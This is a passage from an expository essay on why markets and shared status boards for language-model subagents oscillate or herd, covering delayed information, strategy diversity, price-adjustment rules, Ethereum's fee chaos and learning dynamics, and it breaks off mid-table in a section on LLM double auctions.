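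A public report of the previous round's travel times reduced the average travel time to 71 minutes. Simple simulated learners, however, made nearly balanced choices without the report, and their choices swung widely with it. An owner therefore cannot tell from older simulations whether a status board will steady a particular language model's choices or make them swing.

The way the board presents the state may matter too. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read a description of the others' positions and chose whether to move. GPT agents synchronised when they read a short numerical summary but not when they read a histogram, and at the stronger of two settings Claude agents did the reverse. The agents shared no scarce resource, so the experiment measured synchronisation but not any harm from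 it.

### When prediction helps and when it harms

An agent that knows its figures are old can use them to estimate the present state of the system. *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents* (Kephart, Hogg and Huberman, 1990) examines two methods. Some agents extrapolated from recent changes in usage, as technical analysts do with share prices. Their predictions were based on the system's actual behaviour, but they couldn't allow for the effect of their own reactions. Other agents reasoned from a model of how everyone else decides. They did extremely well when that model was very accurate and could do very badly when it was slightly wrong. Combining the two methods worked well because the agents kept correcting the model against observed usage.

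Even a single owner that can read every subagent's instructions would probably struggle to supply an accurate enough model, because small errors made this kind of prediction fail. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that even a fully documented language model is hard to predict exactly.

In the road experiment, prompting agents to predict what others would do made congestion worse. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded, the average trip took 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. None of the ten groups corrected this imbalance within 100 rounds.

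Each agent predicted how the others would react to the tip, but not that they would also react to the warning. This problem didn't arise when only a few agents were warned. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned and 95 with everyone warned. Too many of the agents that saw only the travel times chose the emptier road, so a few warned agents avoiding it brought the split closer to even.

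Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. In a market, a subagent built on a different model from the majority could similarly earn credits just by choosing differently, without doing better work.

### Why larger errors can steady the system

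If σ in the two-processor example rises from 0.25 to 0.75, each subagent's view of the payoffs becomes three times as inaccurate. Its choices then depend less on small differences in payoff, and β falls from 3.41 to just under 1, so no delay can start an oscillation. But the equilibrium is worse, because more subagents choose the wrong processor. Only 64 per cent use the first one, and the average payoff falls from 6.23 to 6.16.

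This trade is worthwhile if the alternative is the cycle, which averages 5.2, but not if the figures are up to date. Even larger errors push usage towards an even split, regardless of what the processors are worth. An even split yields 5.83 in this example. Billard found a similar conflict, in which the learning settings that prevented oscillation made a poor equilibrium more likely.

Queueing research supports the weaker response. *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) notes that a stronger preference for short queues does not necessarily reduce waiting when the queue lengths are out of date. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) studies a policy that chooses queues partly at random and can even out the work without any record of past queues. It addresses herding in which everyone would make the same choice without seeing the others, unlike an information cascade,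 in which people copy earlier choices and ignore what they privately know.

Each subagent also needs its own independent error, or some other reason to differ from the rest. If the owner adds one random error to the board, all the subagents read the same wrong figure and respond as sharply as before.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with language models. Nine agents each had one job to finish in the last available round. The larger of two servers could complete six jobs, and the smaller could complete two. The official status report was two rounds old and still listed the larger server as down, but all the agents saw a correct record of a request that had just succeeded there. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to the larger server, completed about six jobs and left the smaller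 server idle. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

Fresher news was therefore not enough. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of 0.74, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average. Telling two of the models that nine agents were still waiting did not solve the problem. The researchers then gave each agent a number with no explanation, and kept the evidence the same:

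| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Agents with different numbers completed more jobs than agents with shared numbers, because agents within a group no longer all chose the same server. The overall share of requests to each server was nearly the same in both cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna almost entirely ignored them.

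An explicit rule worked for some models. It sent agents with random numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and the rest to the larger one. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, short of eight because chance sometimes put too many or too few agents on the smaller server. A single owner who knows the capacities could do better by having an orchestrator assign seven agents to the larger server and two to the smaller, which would complete eight jobs every time.

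### Turning requests away at random

Resources can limit oscillation by refusing some requests, without any change to how agents choose. In *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) had each of two resources reject new requests at random, with a probability proportional to its current load. A rejected agent tried the other resource. When many agents choose the same resource because their load figures are out of date, rejections move some of them to the other resource before the figures reflect the extra load.

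Klein and colleagues tested random rejection with 20 simulated agents and two resources. In one test, where agents waited in queues, information that was 100 time units old raised the average completion time from 160 to 167 units, and random rejection lowered it to 161. About a third of requests were rejected, whether or not there was any oscillation to prevent.

The second test resembled a cinema, where the best seats go first and late arrivals get worse ones. Random rejection restored the average quality of the places, but agents completed fewer tasks because rejected ones lost time. Multiplying average quality by the number of completed tasks gives the total value:

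| Age of figures | No rejection | Random rejection | Rejection only during oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 9.6 × 331 = 3,178 | 9.7 × 303 = 2,939 | 9.5 × 327 = 3,107 |
| 50 units | 9.1 × 332 = 3,021 | 9.8 × 303 = 2,969 | 9.6 × 311 = 2,986 |
| 100 units | 7.6 × 331 = 2,516 | 9.6 × 300 = 2,880 | 9.3 × 305 = 2,837 |

By this measure, rejection helped only with the oldest figures, when it raised the total by about 14 per cent. With a delay of 50, it improved quality but slightly reduced the total. The method's value therefore depends on whether the owner cares more about the number of tasks done or their quality.

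The last column shows a selective version, in which each resource regularly checked its recent usage for repeating swings and began rejecting requests only when it found them. It also compared its usage with the other resource's to avoid reacting to ordinary changes in demand, which make both busier or quieter together, whereas old information makes one fill as the other empties. This version kept most of the benefit at long delays and removed most of the harm when the figures were current. Klein and colleagues had not yet tried it with more than two resources.

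Klein and colleagues chose rejection because nobody controls how the agents decide in an open system. A single owner controls how its subagents decide, and may need to use that control to make rejection work. In one version of Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, without any failure, 16 agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the last round. All 16 first chose the larger server, which accepted six. The ten rejected agents all moved to the smaller server, which accepted two, and the eight it rejected all went back to the larger one. When agents couldn't see those counts, the rejected ones mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

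Rejected requests can also all return at the same time. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of systems that switch to a second language-model provider when the first one fails, describes 100 requests arriving together at a provider that accepts only about 15 a minute. The provider rejects most of them, and each program waits exactly two seconds before retrying, so the requests arrive together again. In the tests, this loop shut the system out of the backup provider completely. Waits of random length would spread out the retries, for the same reason that different numbers helped the nine agents.

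## Whether diverse strategies stabilise the system

If different random numbers can help copies of one model, a broader remedy may be to use subagents that differ in other ways. Subagents that follow the same rule and read the same prices react together, and when those prices are old, their joint reaction overshoots the equilibrium. A market with a mixed population should therefore be steadier.

The road and server experiments support the first two steps but don't establish the conclusion, because subagents that differ in skill, cost or personality can still respond to a price at the same time and in the same direction.

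### Rewarding strategies that work

Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, proposed a way to create variety without planning it. Each agent follows a strategy for using the available figures, such as acting on usage from 5 or 20 time units ago. Agents sometimes change strategy and are more likely to pick strategies that have been earning more.

An agent could gain by using older figures if usage swings in a regular cycle, because figures from one full cycle ago match the present better than figures from half a cycle ago.

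For two resources, the equations are

df/dt = −α [ f(t) − Σₛ pₛ ρ(f(t − τₛ)) ]

dpₛ/dt = −γ [ pₛ − ηₛ ]

The first equation is the earlier one for resource choice, except that each strategy s now has its own delay τₛ, weighted by pₛ, the fraction of agents using that strategy. In the second, γ is the rate at which agents reconsider their strategies, and ηₛ, the probability of picking strategy s, equals that strategy's share of the agents' total earnings.

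Suppose 60 of 100 subagents use new prices and earn 5 credits each, while 40 use older prices and earn 7.5 each. Both groups earn 300 credits in total, so a subagent that reconsiders is equally likely to pick either strategy. The share of subagents using older prices therefore rises from 40 per cent towards 50, and rises further if that strategy still earns more per subagent.

Rewards of this kind stabilised the chaotic version of the two-processor example. Youssefmir and Huberman gave the agents 100 strategies, with delays spaced evenly from 5 to 45, and set both α and γ to 1. At the start, 99 per cent of the agents used a delay of 5. No agent ever had fresher information than that, and a delay of 5 is almost nine times the critical delay of 0.57 that applies when all agents share one delay.

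### How wide the mix must be

With a fixed mix of delays, a small disturbance grows or fades as e^(λt), where

λ + α + αβ Σₛ pₛ e^(−λτₛ) = 0

and β is again the steepness of the agents' response. The mix is stable if every solution λ has a negative real part. The sum in the equation measures how far the groups act in step. In a swing that repeats every 20 time units, agents with delays of 10 and 20 see opposite halves of the cycle. One group joins the first processor while the other leaves it, and their reactions cancel.

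Hogg and Huberman worked out the least diversity a system needs to be stable. In the processor example, where β is 3.41, an even spread of delays from 5 to 45 is stable, but the system would begin to oscillate if the agents' response were about a tenth steeper. An even spread from 5 to 25 is unstable, even though the average delay is 10 units shorter. For the system to be stable, the spread has to be wide compared with the average delay.

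Agents with current usage figures can also stabilise the rest. If a fraction z of the agents has no delay, they and the equation's first, damping term correct a disturbance with strength 1 + βz. The delayed agents can amplify it with strength β(1 − z) at most. The correction is at least as strong as the amplification when z is (β − 1)/(2β) or more, which is 35 per cent here. An owner could therefore prevent this oscillation by giving just over a third of its subagents live usage figures, however old the others' figures are.

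### Why calm systems break into bursts

When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents with the same 100 strategies, usage mostly stayed near the level the equations predict, with occasional bursts of large swings. Share prices and exchange rates show the same pattern, which economists call clustered volatility.

Bursts of instability can begin because steady usage removes the differences in reward between strategies. While usage is steady, figures from 5 units ago and 45 units ago are the same, so every strategy earns equally. Agents keep switching, and the mix of strategies drifts at random. Many mixes are stable, so usage stays steady until the drift reaches an unstable one. Usage then starts to swing, some strategies earn more than others again, and the rewards bring the mix back to a stable one, though not necessarily the one it left. Because of this drift, adding agents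 steadies the system less than ordinary averaging would suggest.

Youssefmir and Huberman examined the drift more closely with 2,000 agents and only three delays: 0, 3 and 5. By the calculation above, usage is certain to be stable while at least about 700 agents use current figures, but in calm periods nothing keeps the number that high. At a switching rate of γ = 0.01, bursts were rare but slow to fade, while at γ = 0.2 they ended sooner but started more often.

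Varying agents' preferences, like varying their delays, can stabilise the system. In another simulation, all 5,000 agents had information 10 units old, and the 20 strategies differed in a fixed preference, between −1 and 1, that agents added to the first processor's payoff. According to the equations, rewards steady this system too, and the first processor gets 75 per cent of the agents instead of 70, which is better because both payoffs are equal at 75. In one stable mix, about three-quarters of the agents strongly prefer the first processor and a quarter strongly prefer the second, so hardly anyone reacts to the payoff information. An orchestrator could make that division directly. In the simulation, however, agents kept switching, and bursts appeared here as well.

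An owner could stop the drift by fixing how many subagents use each strategy, but Youssefmir and Huberman warn that a fixed mix may not stay stable if the payoffs change. Making some subagents pick strategies at random is not a safe substitute, because it pulls the mix towards an even spread. That would help when delays range from 5 to 45, where an even spread is stable, but would tend to cause more bursts when they range from 5 to 25. Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004), in *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, extended the model to many resources and proposed a smoothing filter instead.

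### How alike copies of a model are

The reward mechanism can spread agents across strategies only if the agents actually behave differently under each one. Waldspurger and colleagues warned in 1992 that the variety of people's opinions and methods can make human economies more stable than computer networks, which may be less diverse. Subagents built on a single language model are an extreme case of low diversity.

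Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, because models generate text partly at random. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that repeated calls with the same prompt are still draws from one distribution. Copies given the same prompt therefore have the same tendencies, and their answers differ only by chance.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how strong those shared tendencies are. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others would earn a reward only if their answer differed from a partner's. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

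| Partners | Any valid answer | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |

The models often correctly wrote in their reasoning that an obscure answer was best, yet copies still gave the same answer in about a quarter of cases. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 per cent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93 per cent. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduced matching, but people were still better at differing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer ones in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment also crowded together.

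Mixing models from several companies helps less than the table might suggest, because models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, below the best single model's 91 per cent, although for 98 per cent of the questions at least one model was right.

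Shared errors matter for stability because independent errors are what softened the response to old figures in the two-processor example. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that reflected the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. If those leftovers have variance v and an average correlation c, the average over n agents has variance

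v [ c + (1 − c)/n ]

Only the second part shrinks as agents join. In their data c was about 0.48, so six such subagents together would have 57 per cent of one subagent's variance, compared with 17 per cent if they were independent. That makes the six equivalent to about 1.8 independent subagents, and adding more could never raise this above about 2.1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a lower figure from a prediction market, where ten specially tuned forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

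The correlation rose with the models' general ability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but a small effect would be hard to detect with only 21 pairs of models. Kim and colleagues found an effect in their larger sample.

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. They then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming the asset was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than its displayed value. With only language models trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those of random traders. Subagents that think alike may therefore allocate compute well while the status board is accurate, but all make the same mistake when it is wrong.

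### Whether prompts create enough variety

Giving each copy a different persona to play is an easy way to vary subagents. Ballestero and colleagues found that personas based on their human participants made copies match less often. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) calls it "persona collapse" when agents in a population behave alike despite having many different personas.

Prompts can change how a model trades. In *THEATRON* (2026), a GPT model with no persona held its Apple shares in 90 per cent of decisions, while an overconfident persona made every tested model trade more. But giving two subagents the same persona may not make their trades any more varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the overconfident persona produced the same 102 actions in each of five runs.

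Telling agents to go against the majority can also fail to spread out their requests. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one of them. If each had requested it independently with a probability of one third, they would have overloaded it in 26 per cent of rounds. Groups of three cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds. Three contrarians, told to do the opposite of what most would do, overloaded it in 70 per cent, and three optimists in 89 per cent.

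All these groups looked almost perfectly diverse by a standard measure based on correlation. Correlation compares only how agents depart from their average request rates and ignores the rates themselves. Three optimists that each request the resource nine times in ten can therefore be uncorrelated and still overload it almost constantly. An owner checking logs for herding should look at total demand as well as correlation.

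Randomness is easier to add outside the model. Mori and Johnson found that randomly reversing 15 per cent of final decisions kept choices more unpredictable than a temperature setting did. Subagents may also diverge on their own. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) cites work in which identical agents developed distinct personalities and memories by interacting. Subagents that start fresh on every job would have little chance to do this.

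### Which differences help

In the two-processor model, agents respond to the gap between the two processors' payoffs. If one subagent costs 2 credits more to run than another on either processor, the extra cost cancels out of the gap, and both react in the same way. Differences in skill can make the system less stable, because a subagent whose work is worth twice as much on both processors faces twice the gap and responds more sharply to a small change in crowding. A cost that applies to only one processor helps. A subagent whose files sit on the second processor has a lasting reason to stay there, which works much like the fixed preferences in the 5,000-agent simulation.

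Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compared several kinds of variety in a simulated stock market where automated advisers manage many clients' savings. The main measure was how far the advisers' trades pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1 per cent of cases:

| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | no measurable change |
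| Large random noise in each adviser's opinions | 12% larger |
| Different settings for the automatic risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Different settings, slower trades and a limit on trading under stress | 63% smaller |

Different opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The large falls came from risk rules that made everyone sell at once, so the helpful change was to vary those rules. The advisers were simple programs calibrated to data on language models, which makes the mechanism clearer but does not show how closely real models would follow it.

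A compute market could have the same weakness. Suppose five subagents disagree about which part of a program to repair, but all stop bidding when the price passes 10 credits. A rise from 10 to 11 then removes all demand at once. If their limits are instead 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each 1-credit rise removes only one bidder.

Varying the advisers' settings helped under some selling rules but not others. It reduced the fall by 65 per cent when all of Kohli's advisers sold in response to volatile prices, but had no clear effect when they sold after large losses. Spreading each sale over five days worked better in that case. Using several providers limited the harm from false information that reached only the largest provider's models. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of the advisers, and by 0.19 per cent when it served 10 per cent.

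Variety can also make outcomes less predictable where agents gain by following one another. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) ran markets in which six language models forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and higher forecasts raised the price. When all six were copies of one model, 14 of the 15 models tested either always produced a bubble (a price above 300 for at least three periods) or never did. A market of six different models produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs, although only two of those models did so in markets made up of their own copies.

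More skilled models did not reliably stabilise these markets. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among its own copies, but when it joined five trend-following Qwen models, it began to anticipate their forecasts. It earned more than they did and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend, but its more cautious forecasts dampened the swings. An internal market could develop similar feedback if subagents buy half-finished work to resell, because each bid then depends on what the bidder expects others to pay later.

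When crowding makes a resource worse, whether diversity helps may depend on how scarce the resource is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for between one and six places. A mixed group that learned from its results almost never overloaded the resource when there were places for more than about 60 per cent of the agents. When there were places for fewer than half, it did worse than a group of identical agents that did not learn. The models tended to form two opposed groups of three, and a whole group arriving at once overloads a resource with only one or two places.

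However, Johnson calculated the results for those identical agents by assuming that each chose independently at random, with exactly the right probability for the number of places, so they were unlike copies of a model reacting to the same news. Identical agents that learned from their results did worst of all when places were scarce, so among learners the mixed group still did better.

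## Prices that never settle

Mixing strategies changes how subagents respond to a price, but the rule that sets the price can also cause instability, even when every subagent has current figures and responds sensibly. Under one common rule, a program called a market maker posts a price for each resource and asks the subagents how much they would buy. It raises the price if demand exceeds supply and lowers it otherwise. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping".

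### Substitutes settle, complements can circle

*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) studied a version in which each price changes continuously, at a rate equal to excess demand (demand minus supply). Economists had already proved that such prices reach equilibrium from any starting point if the resources are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one raises demand for all the others. For example, if one of two interchangeable processors becomes expensive, some subagents switch to the other, and the gap between the prices closes.

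Many computing resources are complements instead. For example, a program can't use a processor without memory. Scarf built a market of three traders and three goods in which complements keep prices moving forever. In a compute version, the tester owns one unit of processor time and needs equal amounts of processor time and memory. The searcher owns one unit of memory and needs memory and bandwidth, and the drafter owns one unit of bandwidth and needs bandwidth and processor time. Each sells what it owns at the posted price and spends the income on the pair it needs.

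If P, M and B are the prices of processor time, memory and bandwidth, the tester has P credits and can buy P/(P + M) of each resource in its pair. Adding up everyone's demand and subtracting the supply gives

dP/dt = P/(P + M) + B/(B + P) − 1

dM/dt = M/(M + B) + P/(P + M) − 1

dB/dt = B/(B + P) + M/(M + B) − 1

Supply equals demand only when the three prices are equal, say at 1 credit each. Suppose they start at 1.2, 1 and 0.748. Demand is then 0.93 units for processor time, 1.12 for memory and 0.96 for bandwidth. The price of memory rises above its equilibrium level. Bandwidth, already too cheap, gets even cheaper because its low price leaves the drafter with little to spend.

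Scarf proved that these prices never reach equilibrium. The traders spend exactly what they earn, which keeps the sum of the squared prices constant, and the equations also keep the product P × M × B constant. In this example the squares add up to 3, and the product is 1 at equilibrium. But the product starts at about 0.90 and stays there, so the prices circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

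A real market maker changes prices in separate steps. Each step moves the prices in a straight line off the curve, so they spiral outward. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. A small circle grows by about 15 per cent per lap if each step changes a price by a tenth of the excess demand, and by about 1.4 per cent if each step is a hundredth of it.

This example is extreme, since each trader owns only one good and wants goods in fixed proportions. Scarf therefore built smoother examples, in which prices that start near equilibrium move away from it and end up in a repeating cycle. He concluded that instability was probably common, but acknowledged that real goods might not complement one another in such varied ways. He also noted that prices settle if all traders have the same needs and the same initial holdings. Copies of one subagent with equal holdings would therefore avoid this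 problem, though their similarity causes others.

The source of the subagents' income matters too. Suppose the owner holds all the resources and gives each subagent 1 credit per round, so that the tester buys 1/(P + M) of each resource in its pair. The excess demand for every resource is then the downhill slope of a single function,

Φ = P + M + B − ln(P + M) − ln(M + B) − ln(B + P)

This function has one lowest point, where all three prices are 1. The same price rule now moves prices downhill to that point and stops, although the subagents' needs are as complementary as before. Prices circle in this market because price changes also change what each subagent can spend. This happens when an owner lets subagents resell their compute allowances, but not when it sells compute for fixed allowances of credits.

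### How large a step is too large

Even a market for a single resource can fail to settle if its price changes in steps that are too large. A common rule changes the price by a fraction d of the relative excess demand:

new price = old price × [1 + d × (demand − supply)/supply]

Let e be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the price is a small fraction u above equilibrium, demand falls short of supply by a fraction eu, and the rule cuts the price by deu. The remaining gap is

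new u = (1 − de) × u

The gap shrinks only if 1 − de lies between −1 and 1, so de must be below 2. If de is between 1 and 2, the price overshoots, but by less each time. If de is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. With d = 1/8, the market is stable near equilibrium only if a 1 per cent price rise removes less than 16 per cent of demand.

That may sound easy to satisfy, but subagents that value compute almost equally can break it. Suppose 100 subagents each want one slot per round. The owner can serve all of them but wants to serve 50 on average. If their values are spread evenly from 9 to 11 credits, the equilibrium price is 10 and the elasticity there is 10. The gap then shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round. If the values lie between 9.5 and 10.5, the elasticity is 20 and de is 2.5, so the gap grows by half each round and changes direction:

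| Round | Price | Subagents that buy a slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.04 | 46 |
| 2 | 9.94 | 56 |
| 3 | 10.09 | 41 |
| 4 | 9.86 | 64 |
| 5 | 10.20 | 30 |
| 6 | 9.69 | 81 |
| 7 | 10.44 | 6 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 100 |
| 9 | 10.45 | 5 |

From then on the price jumps between a low range of about 9.2 to 9.5 and a high range of about 10.3 to 10.7. It stays within 8 per cent of equilibrium, but almost every subagent runs in one round and almost none in the next.

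More bidders for the same supply also make demand more elastic. When the bidders' values are spread evenly, the elasticity is the number of bidders divided by the number of slots, times the price divided by the range of values. Exact copies with the same task have a range of zero, so they all stop buying at the same price. If 100 copies compete for 50 slots, no step size will produce a posted price at which exactly 50 buy, but an auction can choose 50 by breaking ties at random.

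### Chaos in Ethereum's fee

Ethereum, a public network that millions of people have used, sets a price by this rule. It processes transactions in batches called blocks, and every transaction in a block must pay a base fee. The target is for blocks to be half full on average. After each block, the rule adjusts the fee, with the target as the supply. When researchers analysed the network in 2021 and 2022, d was 1/8, so a completely full block raised the fee by 12.5 per cent and an empty one lowered it by 12.5 per cent.

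In *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) derived a limit on d below which this fee converges from any starting fee if demand never changes. If twice as many users arrive as the target allows, and their values are spread evenly, a step of 1/8 meets that limit when the range of values is at least about 13.8 per cent of the middle value. The local condition above requires 12.5 per cent, so in this case a fee that is stable near equilibrium nearly always converges from any starting fee too.

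In one example, each block holds up to 1,000 transactions, with a target of 500. 3,000 users arrive with values spread evenly from 200 to 230. The equilibrium fee is 225, and the elasticity at that fee is 45, almost three times the limit of 16. Blocks swing between full and empty for ever, but the fee stays within 12.5 per cent of equilibrium, so a chart of the fee would look fairly calm.

Leonardos and colleagues also proved that for any fixed step d, some spread of values makes the fee chaotic under the mathematicians Li and Yorke's formal definition. The fee then has repeating cycles of every length, as well as uncountably many starting points whose paths keep coming close together and separating again. The proof finds a starting fee that rises twice and then falls back to its original level or lower, which is enough to establish chaos by Li and Yorke's theorem.

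Keeping unserved requests made the swings more frequent in the simulations. When the network discarded every request whose maximum fee was below the current fee, blocks almost never alternated between full and empty. When it kept requests whose maximum was up to a third below the current fee, blocks alternated about as often as under any looser policy. When the fee drops, the stored requests all become valid, and together they fill a block and push the fee back up. A compute market that keeps unserved bids could have the same surges.

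### Steady averages despite chaos

A price that never settles may still keep usage close to its target on average. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) showed that when Ethereum's fee does not converge, blocks are fuller than the target in the long run, but by at most 6.27 per cent when the adjustment parameter d is 1/8. This limit holds for any distribution of users' valuations. In real data the excess was about 2.9 per cent at first, and about 2.0 per cent after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks.

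The proof relies on the fee staying within limits. Its rises and falls must therefore cancel out over a long period, so the overfull and underfull blocks must nearly cancel out too. They don't cancel exactly because a full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875, and the product is 0.984. A full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee slightly lower, which attracts extra demand. If an empty block divided the fee by 1.125 instead, the excess would vanish. Leonardos and colleagues proved that such an exponential rule meets the target exactly on average, even when the fee never settles.

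This result helps a compute market only if usage can be averaged over time. In the example with 100 subagents, an owner that could serve all 100 in a busy round and about 6 in the next would average about 53 slots per round, close to the 50 it wanted. If the hardware has only 50 slots, the owner can serve only 50 of the 100 willing buyers in the busy round, and still serves about 6 in the next. Average use falls to about 28 slots, and the idle slots can't be saved for later. An owner with a daily token budget could tolerate such swings much better than one with a fixed set of processors.

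### Chaos among subagents that learn

Subagents can produce the same overshooting without a market maker if they learn from experience which resource to use. In multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, a subagent keeps a probability of choosing each resource. After each round it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that resource's cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The learning rate ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the subagent reacts to costs.

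Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed a large population that uses this rule to choose between two routes. The routes can equally be processors whose waiting times grow with their load. If N is the total load and x the share on the first processor, the waits are αNx on the first and βN(1 − x) on the second. The share then changes as follows:

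new x = x / [x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b))]

a = (α + β) N ln(1/(1 − ε)),  b = β/(α + β)

Here b is the equilibrium share, and a combines the load with the learning rate. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the share's gap from b by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). The limit for posted prices has the same form.

With equal processors, b is ½ and the limit is 8. Up to that limit, every mixed starting point leads to an even split. Above it, the choices alternate between two lopsided splits from nearly every starting point. With unequal processors, the choices become chaotic once a is large enough.

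Suppose every subagent adds one second to the wait on its processor, and ε is 0.1. Then a is about 0.21 times the load, so the split between equal processors settles if the load is at most about 38 subagents. With 52 subagents, the share on the first processor eventually alternates between about 10 and 90 per cent.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average share over time still equals the equilibrium share, whether the system cycles or is chaotic. But waits get longer, because most subagents are on the crowded processor in every round. The average wait is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the best possible, where V is the variance of the share over time. With 52 subagents, the average wait is 64 per cent longer than an even split would give. At very high loads, it approaches twice the best possible.

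*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that other standard learning rules also become chaotic in large populations. Losses are larger when waits rise faster than the load. If waits grow as the load to the power p, the long-run average wait can be 2^p times the best possible, which is four times for p = 2. To guarantee convergence, designers divide the learning rate by the largest possible congestion, but in a large population the agents then hardly respond to the waits they experience.

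The units of measurement matter for the same reason. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) notes that the dynamics depend only on the learning step multiplied by the costs. If a programmer switches the logs from seconds to milliseconds without changing the step, every subagent reacts a thousand times as strongly.

Small groups can also fail to settle, but only with extreme learning rates. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two agents that choose between two resources, with costs scaled between 0 and 1. With equal resources and a learning rate ε of 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995, nearly every start in which both agents used the same probabilities led to an endless two-step cycle. With one resource 1.4 times as costly as the other and ε = 1 − e^(−40),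 the choices were chaotic. In Chotibut and colleagues' terms, a was 10 in the first case, above a limit of 8, and 24 in the second, above a limit of about 10.7.

A small change to the rule prevents both failures. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that choices converge in every congestion game when each agent instead multiplies its probabilities by 1 − ε × cost, even if the agents learn at different rates. The multiplier must stay positive, so ε must be less than 1 divided by the highest possible cost. If crowding can produce a wait of up to 100 seconds, ε must be below 0.01. A higher possible load therefore requires a smaller ε, which makes subagents learn more slowly.

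### Language models in a double auction

Language models don't follow a fixed formula when they trade, so these limits can't predict whether their prices will settle. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested this with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and no market maker sets the price. They repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people who knew only their own values traded at prices that moved close to equilibrium.

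Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' maximum prices and the sellers' minimum prices both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. A market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns each. On each turn, the program picked a random agent that had not traded that round and let it post an offer. An offer that met the best one on the other side became a trade immediately, and the program rejected any offer that did not improve on the best one from the same side. All the agents in a market ran on the same model, and there were ten markets for each model.

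The table gives averages for the first and last rounds. Price spread is the standard deviation of trade prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Captured gains are the traders' combined profits as a share of the highest possible total.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 → 5 | Trades, round 1 → 5 | Captured gains, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
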